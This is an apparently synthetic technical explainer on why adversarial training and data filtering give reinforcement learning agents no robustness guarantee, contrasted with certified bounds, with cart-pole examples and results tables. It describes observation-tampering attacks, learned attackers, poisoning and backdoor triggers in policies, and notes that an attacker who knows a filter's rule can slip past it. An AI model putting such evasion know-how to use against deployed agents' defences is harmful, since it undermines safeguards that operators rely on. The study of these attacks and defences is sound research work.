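# Why adversarial training and data filtering give reinforcement learning no robustness guarantee, and what certification adds

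## Attacks on reinforcement learning agents and what a guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play Atari games and Go, control robots and drive vehicles. The agent's decision rule is usually a neural network, and a small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output entirely. Someone who can tamper with what an agent observes, or with the data it learned from, can therefore make a competent agent fail.

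Most defences against such tampering are supported by experiments, in which their designers attack the defended agent in the ways they know and report how much reward it still collects. A smaller group of researchers computes certificates, which are bounds that hold for every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Both methods can produce a figure for "reward under attack", but the experimental figure covers only the attacks that were tried.

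### The cart, the pole and the notation

*Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of test problems, describes a pole attached to a cart on a frictionless track. At every time step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step. The episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it ends after 500 steps in the newer version of the task and after 200 in the older one, where a perfect score is therefore 200.

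A Markov decision process, written (S, A, R, p, γ), describes this mathematically. S is the set of states, here all combinations of the four numbers, and A is the set of actions, left and right. R gives the reward for a step. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because this probability doesn't depend on anything before s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ. With γ = 1, the total reward is the number of steps.

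A policy π turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The return of one episode is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and J(π) is the expected return. This expectation averages over the random starting position in cart-pole, and in other tasks it may also average over random transitions and the policy's own random choices. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If the pole leans right, pushing the cart right, back under the pole, might have a Q-value of 180 and pushing it left a Q-value of 10. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates these values, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The policy is fixed once training ends and the weights stop changing. An attacker can defeat a fixed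 DQN just by reversing the order of two estimates at a bad moment.

### Tampering with observations and with training data

At deployment, the attacker changes the observation. The environment is in state s, the policy receives s + δ, and the action it chooses takes effect in the true state s. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives a sample cart-pole observation with a pole angle of 0.023 radians. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to 0.05 can report any angle between −0.027 and 0.073, so the pole can appear to lean the opposite way while its true angle stays the same.

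In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the recorded experience or rewards used for training, so the agent learns the wrong behaviour. The damage may appear everywhere or, with a backdoor, only when the agent observes a trigger pattern the attacker chose.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to defeat trained neural policies by altering their observations. They took policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms, and changed the input images with the fast gradient sign method, which computes how a loss depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the policy's preferred action less likely. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases, although storing the image in the usual 8 bits per pixel would erase a change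 that small. A variant that concentrates its changes on a few pixels added a fake ball below the real one in Pong. An attacker without the victim's weights could compute the perturbations on another policy for the same game, even one trained with a different algorithm, and they often still worked, though less well.

This method treats each frame as a separate problem. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic and proves that they can miss the worst case, because spoiling the agent's best action now may do less harm than steering it into a bad state over many steps. Later attacks plan over many steps. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker facing a fixed policy has its own Markov decision process, in which its action is the false observation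 and its reward is the negative of the victim's. An attacker can therefore be trained by reinforcement learning, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did without using the victim's gradients. Sun's group then reduced the computation this search needs for image inputs. Their learned component chooses only how the victim's action probabilities should shift, and a second component computes the image change that shifts them.

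Other attacks do not tamper with the victim's sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes simulated robot games in which an opponent beats the victim through its behaviour, after training for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the victim. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. Attackers also need less information than they once did. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) is prepared without querying the victim, using recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim. Attacks can now aim at safety as well as reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes attacks that use the victims' own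 value estimates to raise predicted safety costs.

### Threat models

A threat model fixes what an attacker may change and by how much. Every claim of robustness is relative to one.

The most common limit on changes to observations is a norm ball at each time step. The false observation must lie within distance ε of the true one, or ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε for every t. *TCRL* (2026) uses this limit for attacks whose perturbations are coupled over time. The norm determines how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each coordinate, the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, which lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. To interpret ε, a reader also needs the units of each coordinate. In cart-pole, a shift of 0.05 in the pole's angle is about a quarter of the tilt that ends the episode, while a shift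 of 0.05 in the cart's position is 2 per cent of the way to the edge.

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) instead limit the total perturbation over an episode. The attacker must keep √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B, using ℓ2 norms, but can divide the budget B freely among steps. In Pong, it can save the budget for when the ball nears the paddle. It can also choose each perturbation based on everything that has happened so far, whereas the formal analysis in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues assumes an attacker that reacts only to the current state.

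A certificate for a per-step budget can be converted into one for a whole-episode budget, and vice versa, but the converted guarantee is weaker. A shift of 0.05 in each of cart-pole's four coordinates has Euclidean length 0.05 × √4 = 0.1, and 200 such shifts have a combined length of 0.1 × √200, or about 1.41. A certificate for an episode budget of 1.41 therefore covers an attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.05 at each of 200 steps. It must also cover an attacker who uses the whole budget on one false reading, which could move the reported angle by about 80 degrees. A certificate for 0.05 per coordinate per step covers an episode budget of only 0.05, because an attacker with a larger budget could put it all into one coordinate at one step. The gap between these two episode budgets grows with the length of the episode.

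*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a framework for certifying policies against poisoned training data, lets the attacker replace whole trajectories (recorded episodes) with anything. It measures the attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and altered datasets, so adding or removing a trajectory counts as 1 and replacing one counts as 2. If an attacker rewrites 10 of 1,000 recorded episodes, the poisoning size is 20, whatever the new episodes contain.

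### Why a test and a certificate bound opposite sides

Fix a policy and a threat model, and write J* for the lowest expected return that any permitted attacker can force. For per-step limits and γ < 1, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the worst-case value of a fixed policy is the unique solution of

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where B(s) is the set of observations that the attacker may substitute for s. The equation is the ordinary recursion for the value of a policy, except that at each state the attacker picks the most harmful permitted observation. With a handful of states one can solve it by iteration. With images or continuous readings and a neural network, an exact solution is usually out of reach, and researchers have to close in on J* from outside.

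Suppose a cart-pole policy scores 200 undisturbed and the strongest known attack brings it down to 120. That attack is one of the permitted ones, so the worst case is at most 120. Suppose also that a certificate, for the same policy and the same threat model, proves 40. Then the worst case is at least 40:

40 ≤ J* ≤ 120.

A better attack that reduces the score to 70 would lower the upper bound on J* to 70. A sharper proof might raise the lower bound to 55, but no number of attacks can change it. If a thousand attacks fail and leave the score at 200, they show only that J* ≤ 200, which was already known.

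The best known attack may be optimal, in which case 120 would be J* itself. To know that, we would have to prove that no permitted attack does more damage, and that proof would be a certificate.

In practice, stronger attacks do lower the upper bound on an agent's worst-case reward, sometimes by a lot. On two simulated walking robots, an attack that researchers had regarded as strong left the agents with a small positive reward, under a tenth of their normal score. The learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 made the same agents run backwards and collect a large negative reward, so the earlier figure was not the worst case. Their theory concerns an optimal attacker, but the attacker they trained is a neural network that approximates it, so the new figure is still an upper bound.

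Unlike an attack, a certificate can underestimate robustness, so a low one does not show that a policy is fragile. Kumar and colleagues attacked agents that add random noise to their observations and found them far more robust than the certificate guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Such a gap can't be explained until someone finds a tighter certificate or a stronger attack.

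If an operator needs a score of at least 30, the certificate at 40 shows that the agent is good enough. If the operator needs 150, the attack that reached 120 shows that it isn't. Neither number settles the question for a requirement of 100. The bounds can also rank two policies. If one policy's certified return is higher than the return another achieves under an actual attack of the same size, the first has the better worst case, whatever the best attack on either may be. Kumar's group found this in cart-pole and a one-round version of Pong, where the certified return of noise-adding agents was higher than the return of ordinary agents under attack.

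### Soundness, completeness and confidence

A certificate is reliable only if the procedure that computes it is reliable. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions for a verifier, a program that checks whether a network has some property. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports as true everything that is true. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines completeness slightly differently, as never returning "unknown" and reporting violations only where they exist.

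By these definitions, an attack search that answers "robust" whenever it finds no successful attack is a complete verifier, as Szász et al. point out, because it never fails a robust policy. It is not sound, because it also passes fragile policies whose weak spots it missed. Many certification methods overestimate what the attacker can achieve, which keeps them sound but means they sometimes fail to certify a robust policy. For returns, soundness means that the certified number never exceeds J*. Because cart-pole rewards are never negative, zero is a sound but useless certificate for every cart-pole policy, so the tightness of a bound matters as well as its soundness.

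A guarantee proved in theory can fail when the network runs on a real computer. Proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the hardware and software they run on and then change their behaviour. Every verifier they tested passed networks that misbehaved once deployed. Those networks were sabotaged deliberately, but ordinary networks also differ, when run, from the mathematical function the proof covers.

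Many certificates for returns also hold only at a stated confidence level. Nobody can compute the expected return of a complicated policy exactly, so the method estimates it from sampled episodes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and reported bounds at 95 per cent confidence. At those settings, one inequality they use places the whole estimated distribution of returns within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. For a score between 0 and 200, the error in the mean is then at most 2.7. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls probabilistic methods that fall short of strict soundness "probably sound".

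The 5 per cent is the chance of drawing a misleading sample, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the sample was not misleading, the bound holds against every attack. A bound on the expected return does not protect any single episode, so a policy with a certified 40 may still occasionally drop the pole after ten steps. Attack results also have sampling error, which often gets less attention in papers. Each score in the 2017 Atari experiments was an average over ten episodes.

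### Two meanings of "offline"

Researchers use "offline" for two different properties of a certificate. In the first sense, the certificate is computed after training and before deployment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) organises the field around this stage. Runtime methods, by contrast, monitor the agent during operation and may override an unsafe action.

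In the second sense of "offline", the computation uses only logged data and cannot run the policy in question. The data are a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, often produced by other policies. This requirement is much harder to meet than the first. The 10,000 episodes behind the cart-pole and Pong certificates are offline only in the first sense, because they were collected before deployment but by running the policy. With logs alone, one must infer how the policy would perform from what other policies did, and the error in that inference enters the bound. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yao and Du, 2023) attempts the computation from logged data alone, but Du withdrew the manuscript five days after posting it, commenting that its theory and experiments were only partial. The term "offline reinforcement learning", which describes COPA's setting, means that a policy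 learns from logged data, however the result is certified.

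## Adversarial training and why its result is not a bound

Adversarial training is a common heuristic defence for reinforcement learning agents. The trainer attacks the agent while it is learning, hoping to teach it to earn reward even when its observations are false.

In one step of the loop in cart-pole, the pole might lean slightly to the right. The attacker, a program that runs alongside the agent during training, reports a slight lean to the left, so the policy pushes left. The simulator applies that push to the true state, and the pole tips further to the right. The training program stores the false reading, the action and the reward. After a few thousand steps, it adjusts the policy's weights to make actions followed by high returns more likely. It may also update the attacker to suit the new weights before the loop starts again.

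### The max-min objective

Let J(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π when attacker ν chooses its observations. The trainer would like to solve

max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ],

where ν ranges over every attacker that the threat model permits. For any one policy, the inner minimum is its worst-case expected return J*. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective in a more general form that also lets the attacker change how the environment responds to actions.

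Computing the inner minimum exactly is out of reach for all but tiny problems. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, give two reasons. Finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length. Training programs therefore search for a good attacker and use the one they find. Call it ν̂. Since ν̂ is one of the permitted attackers,

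J(π, ν̂) ≥ J*.

Adversarial training maximises an upper estimate of the worst-case score, and that estimate can rise while the true worst case stays the same or falls. Suppose one cart-pole policy scores 150 against the training attacker and has a true worst case of 40, while another scores 120 and has a true worst case of 100. Training would select the first policy because it scores higher against the training attacker.

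J(π, ν̂) can also go up either because the policy becomes more robust or because it becomes harder for this particular search to attack. Many attacks follow the gradient of a learned Q-function, and Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that these attacks fail when the Q-function is poorly learned or its gradients are misleading. A weight update that happens to disrupt the attacker's search therefore counts as progress in training, even if the policy is no more robust.

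The simplest version of the defence did badly in their tests. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts action probabilities in small steps. The ordinary agent scored 3,168 undisturbed and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. An agent trained with an attacker in half the steps scored 174 undisturbed and 42 under attack. An agent trained with an attacker in every step hardly learned to hop and scored 6 undisturbed.

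This was a weak form of adversarial training, though. PPO learns no Q-function, so the training attack searched for observations that the value network rated low, which don't necessarily trigger bad actions. When the group ran a critic-based version again for its 2021 paper, the Hopper agent learned to hop and scored 2,755 without an attack. The strongest attack reduced its score to 291, compared with 636 for an ordinary agent.

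### Why a best robust policy may not exist

The 2020 paper describes the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds the sets B(s) of permitted false observations to the usual five components.

If the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Reporting ŝ in state s leads to state s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), and a large penalty rules out reports outside B(s). The attacker therefore has an optimal deterministic strategy. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that if the attacker is fixed instead, the agent faces a partially observable process. The agent gets only clues about the state, so in general it needs memory to act well.

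When the agent and the attacker can both change, a best policy may not exist. The 2020 paper proves this with a three-state example. The agent can stay or move, and moving takes it from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can report any state as any other.

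Without an attacker, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays elsewhere, which is worth 100 from every state. Under attack it is worth 0, because the attacker reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. A policy that moves or stays with equal probability, whatever it observes, is worth 50 from every state with or without the attack. A policy that always stays is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1.

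A policy at least as good as all of these from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3. To do so, it must always stay in those states, whatever the attacker reports, including "state 1". But then it also stays when it really is in state 1, and earns nothing.

The theorem covers policies that respond only to the current observation, and "best" means best from every starting state at once. If every episode began in state 2, always staying would be optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to find a policy that is best from every state, which is guaranteed to exist in the ordinary setting but does not exist here.

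In a small grid world from the 2021 paper, the agent's policy is a lookup table with no neural network, and the attacker can report only a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The attacker still steers the agent into a trap repeatedly, so improving the network fixes only part of the problem. Memory can help, since a policy with eight memory states, which the researchers computed for that attacker, recovers nearly all of the reward.

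### A bound on the loss, and how little it promises

The 2020 paper does contain a proved limit on what an attack can cost. It uses the total variation distance D between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If a policy pushes right with probability 0.9 on the true reading and 0.7 on a false one, then D = 0.2. According to the theorem,

largest loss of value over all states ≤ α × largest D over all states s and all ŝ in B(s),

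where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|, and max|R| is the largest absolute reward for one step.

With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 × max|R|. But every value lies between −100 and +100 times max|R|, so no attack can reduce a value by more than 200 × max|R|. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01, in every state. In a task such as cart-pole, where rewards are never negative, an attack can reduce a value by at most 100 × max|R|, so D has to be below about 0.005. A deep Q-network always takes its top-rated action, so its D is either 0 or 1, and the bound is useless if the attacker can change the action in even one state.

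Small errors can do serious damage because they compound. Suppose an attack gives the agent a 1 per cent chance of a fatal action at each step. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 200 is 13 per cent, even though it acts correctly at 99 per cent of steps. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps, it would need a fatal-action rate of about 0.1 per cent per step.

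The theorem's constant is slightly too small. Its statement and proof agree, but the first of the two terms in the proof is missing a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With that factor, α is 2 × max|R|/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 × max|R| at γ = 0.99.

A variant of the fatal-action example shows the difference between the published and corrected constants. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every safe step, and −1 for the fatal action and every step after it. If the attack raises the chance of the fatal action from zero to one in 100,000, the agent loses 0.1998 in value, which is more than the 0.1980 allowed by the published constant but within the 0.2000 allowed by the corrected one. A discrepancy of 1 per cent hardly matters in practice, but the example also shows that the corrected bound is almost exact for some tasks. A much tighter bound therefore has to use more information about the task or the policy than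 the discount factor, the largest reward and the largest D.

Training cannot check the condition on D either. The theorem uses the maximum of D over every state, but the training program substitutes a sum over the states it visited. If D is 0 in 9,999 states out of 10,000 and 1 in the last, the average is 0.0001 and the maximum is 1. A random sample of 1,000 of those states misses the bad one nine times out of ten. With continuous readings, there are infinitely many possible states, so they cannot all be checked one by one.

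An intermediate step in the proof uses a less demanding quantity, the discounted average of D over the states that the unattacked policy visits. One could estimate this average for a fixed policy from fresh episodes. The sum in the training loss is not such an estimate, because training has just been reducing D at those same states, the weights change after each measurement, and a gradient search for the worst ŝ may miss it.

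### Penalising sensitivity

D is more useful as a training signal than as a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on D to three standard algorithms, and the PPO version is called SA-PPO. For each visited state, the program looks for the permitted observation that changes the policy's action most, then adjusts the weights to shrink that change. It either runs a noisy gradient search for this observation or replaces the search with a computed upper limit on how far the network's output can move.

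On Hopper, SA-PPO scored about 1,400 under the strongest of the five attacks, while ordinary PPO scored 734. On a simulated humanoid, SA-PPO scored 6,074 under the strongest attack and PPO scored 884. SA-PPO also scored higher on the humanoid without an attack. The researchers repeated the training at least 15 times per robot, and most of the SA-PPO agents beat the PPO agents under attack.

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, also uses computed limits on the network's outputs, but it penalises only changes that matter. Its loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary training loss and an adversarial one. Suppose a deep Q-network rates pushing right at 180 and pushing left at 150, and that under any permitted perturbation the first estimate stays above 170 and the second below 165. The ranking can't flip, but RADIAL requires a safety margin of 15, half the original difference of 30.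 The limits leave a margin of 5, so the penalty is the shortfall of 10 times the original difference, or 300. If the two actions were almost equally good, the penalty would be close to zero, since confusing them would do little harm. Training took between a half and a tenth of the computation that the 2020 penalty needed.

Both methods treat each step separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the drawback with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. The policies that follow these routes may react equally little to a false observation, but a small deviation on the dangerous route is disastrous. Penalising sensitivity therefore does not teach the agent to take the safer route.

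### Training against attackers that plan ahead

One way to account for later consequences is to train the agent against an attacker that also accounts for them. ATLA, a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between updating the agent's network and the attacker's. In the published experiments, it updated each network once before switching to the other, so the attacker had little time to adapt to the agent's current policy.

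The most robust ATLA agents also had a memory and the 2020 penalty. Sun and colleagues later used their own, more efficient attacker in the same alternating loop and called the result PA-ATLA. Such methods need extra episodes to train the attacker, and the agent may learn to beat that attacker in particular. Liang and colleagues noticed that a PA-ATLA agent for Walker, a two-legged robot, had learned to hop on one leg, and suspected that it had overfitted to its attacker.

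Their own method, WocaR-RL, does without a trained attacker. It estimates a worst-case Q-function from ordinary experience, using the recursion

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ ranges over the actions that some permitted false observation of s′ could trigger. Computed limits on the network's output supply a set that contains all of these actions and perhaps some extra ones. An exact solution of the recursion with the larger set would be a lower bound on the worst-case value, and therefore a certificate. But WocaR-RL doesn't solve it exactly. It trains another neural network to fit the recursion on sampled steps, and for continuous actions it approximates the minimum by 50 steps of gradient descent. The fitted value can end up above or below the true one.

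*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also drops the extra network. Its method, Advis, reuses undisturbed training episodes and gives more weight to those that would be more likely under attack. If the policy took an action with probability 0.8 and the attack could push that probability down to 0.6, the step gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weights multiply along the episode, so 20 such steps leave a weight of 0.003, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Advis therefore works on short stretches of episodes and uses weighting formulas that give less variable estimates, some of which introduce bias. Its worst-case probabilities also come from a rule applied to each action separately, and there may be no single attacker that could produce them all. The resulting estimate of return under attack is therefore not guaranteed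 to be an upper or a lower bound on J*.

Schott and colleagues changed the strength of the attacks during training, because an attack that is too strong can make a task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from. In their example, the agent has to cross a narrow bridge. Corrupting every observation on the bridge makes the crossing close to impossible, while the same corruption in an open field does little harm. They limit the attacker so that some policy adapted to the attack can still achieve the worst-case value plus a fraction α of the gap between worst-case and undisturbed value (this α is unrelated to the constant above). If the undisturbed value is 200, the worst case is 40 and α is 0.6, such a policy must be able to get 40 + 0.6 × 160 = 136.

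The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with attacks on observations only. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave wider protection, and training against the adaptive attacker with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than either across the attack strengths tested. Training against an attacker that doesn't use its full strength is sensible, but it makes the return seen in training an even looser upper estimate of the worst-case return.

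### What stronger attacks did to robust agents

Sun and colleagues took agents that earlier papers had presented as robust and attacked them with three increasingly sophisticated methods. The first, Robust Sarsa from 2020, learns its own Q-function for the victim and follows the gradient at each step. The second is the learned attacker of 2021, and the third is their own two-part attacker, which also plans over many steps. They kept the perturbation budget for each robot, including the four-legged Ant, the same across attacks and averaged every figure over 50 episodes.

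| Robot and training | No attack | Robust Sarsa (2020) | Learned attacker (2021) | Two-part attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Walker, ordinary PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
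| HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |

When tested with Robust Sarsa alone, the SA-PPO Ant appears to keep 79 per cent of its return under attack. With the same weights and attack budget, its return falls to −1,296 against the two-part attacker. SA-PPO held up better on HalfCheetah, where the agent kept 2,512 of its 3,632 return under attack, though its undisturbed return was only about half the ordinary agent's.

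Tuning an old attack can sometimes show that an agent is less robust than it looked, without the need for a new attack. Andam and colleagues trained six kinds of robust agent and attacked each with 2,328 attackers, which used the three methods in the table with different settings and random seeds. Earlier papers had typically used between 30 and 200. The settings that worked best against one defence were mostly not the ones that worked best against another, so an agent can look robust because a small fixed set of attackers happens to leave out the settings that work best against it.

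The WocaR-RL agent that Andam's group trained for HalfCheetah scored 5,666 undisturbed and −89 against its strongest attacker. The WocaR-RL agent for Walker fell from 6,403 to 185. The group trained both with its own code, so part of the drop may come from differences in implementation. Advis had the highest worst score on all three robots tested, with 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker. Those figures are still upper bounds on its worst case, and Andam's group also designed and tuned Advis.

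The group found that averages over attackers can hide the failures that matter most. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median return failed catastrophically against a few attackers. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the minimum return is more relevant, and adding attackers to the test can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Retraining against a winning opponent

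*Adversarial Policies*, by Adam Gleave and colleagues, tests a defence through a full cycle of attack, retraining and renewed attack. In one of its games, You Shall Not Pass, a simulated humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacker controls the blocker and can influence what the runner observes only by moving the blocker's body, so this threat model has no perturbation budget.

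A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversarial one won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner's readings of its opponent were causing the falls. When the researchers replaced those readings with constant values, the runner beat the same adversarial blocker in 99 per cent of games.

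The researchers then continued training the runner against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate dropped from 87 per cent to about 10, so by the usual standard the defence had worked. They next used the same attack method to train a new blocker against the retrained runner. The new blocker won at least as often as the first one originally had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

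After retraining against only the adversary, the runner could no longer play well against a normal opponent. A second runner, trained against both, lost to the normal blocker 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent before retraining, and a new adversary beat this runner too.

Gleave and colleagues saw some promise in the result. The new blocker had to interfere physically with the runner, which suggests that retraining had fixed the runner's specific failure when it saw a body on the ground. They proposed training against a large and growing population of opponents. That might well leave fewer weaknesses, but training against a finite population can't show that none remain.

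### What adversarial training does achieve

The methods are still useful. Under the strongest attack in each row of the table, every robustly trained agent does better than the ordinary agent for the same robot. On Ant, the ordinary agent's return falls to −2,580, SA-PPO's to −1,296 and ATLA's to 220, while PA-ATLA, which trained against the two-part attacker, keeps 2,986. These returns are only upper bounds on each policy's worst case, so they cannot establish which policy has the better worst case. But when the same attackers keep failing against one policy and succeeding against another, it is reasonable to prefer the first. If the concern is sensor noise or an attacker with known tools, the measured return may be close to what the operator needs to know.

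RADIAL, WocaR-RL, Advis and one version of SA-PPO also compute proven limits on the network's output that hold for every permitted perturbation of a given observation. Each proof covers only that observation and the current weights, which the next update changes. Oikarinen and colleagues declined to call RADIAL a certified defence because it can't provide certificates for data it hasn't seen.

Such training can still make a policy easier to certify. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues proved that no permitted perturbation would change any of their agent's actions during the test episodes, so none could lower its score in those episodes. They wrote in 2020 that for most tasks, the complexity of the environment made it impossible to certify a reward.

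## Filtering training data and removing triggers

Adversarial training prepares an agent for false observations, but it relies on the training rewards and records being correct. An attacker who alters them can plant a backdoor during training, and a dishonest supplier can sell a finished policy that already contains one. The usual heuristic defences against poisoning are filters. Some screen the data before the agent learns from it, and others screen a finished policy's observations or actions.

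### What each kind of filter takes in and returns

The simplest filter applies a rule to each record or trajectory in a log of experience and discards whatever fails. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes one such rule. Every task has a smallest and a largest possible reward, so a recorded reward outside that range must be false. In the Atari game Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, two older attacks wrote rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 into the data. A range check catches these and never discards an unaltered record.

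Down-weighting keeps every trajectory but gives suspect ones less influence. Density-ratio weighted cloning applies this to behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to copy the actions in a log. The defender needs a small set of trajectories known to be clean, and trains a classifier to distinguish them from those in the log. The classifier outputs the probability D that a trajectory came from the clean set. If it trains on equal numbers from both, D/(1 − D) estimates how common such a trajectory is in clean data relative to the log, and this ratio is the trajectory's weight. A trajectory with D = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with D = 0.2 gets 0.25.

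Exact ratios would remove the poison completely. Suppose 90 per cent of the log is clean and the other 10 per cent resembles nothing in clean data. The poisoned trajectories get a weight of 0 and the clean ones 1/0.9, or 1.11, so the weighted log has the same averages as clean data. But calculating exact ratios requires knowing clean behaviour exactly, and a small clean set is only a sample of it. A kind of trajectory that makes up 1 per cent of clean experience has a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being absent from a clean set of 50 trajectories. The classifier then has no clean examples of that kind from which to learn that it isn't poison.

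Cleaning at run time alters each observation before the policy receives it. The policy's weights stay the same, so the method suits a buyer who cannot retrain or even inspect the policy.

Other defences examine the policy's behaviour. In competitive games, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to look for such moves and repairs the policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find sequences that reliably make the policy fail. The search tries out sequences of moves in a simulator and extends the promising ones. During deployment, the program compares the opponent's moves with the sequences it found and, when they match, plans a few steps ahead for a safer action. In contests between simulated humanoids, this raised the win rate from 35 to 53 per cent.

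Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the policy's action probabilities during operation. Each step gets the score

½ × Σₖ [(pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ]²,

where pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If a cart-pole policy pushes left with an average probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then a probability of 0.9 is two standard deviations out. The probability of pushing right is out by the same amount, so the score is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. After a set number of high scores in a row, the program starts replacing the policy's actions with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. For cart-pole this would be a poor substitute, because the usual push at step 37 has little to do with which way the pole is leaning now. It also comes too late against an attack that needs only one or two wrong actions.

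*PolicyGuard* (2026) also flags individual steps. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to normal behaviour and treats high uncertainty in the model as a sign of a backdoor.

### Why a filter's error rates do not give a bound

A defender can measure a filter's false alarm rate by sampling clean runs. Yu and colleagues set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 5 per cent of clean scores exceed them. The rate of missed attacks is not fixed in this way because it depends on the attack, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose an attack that passes the filter.

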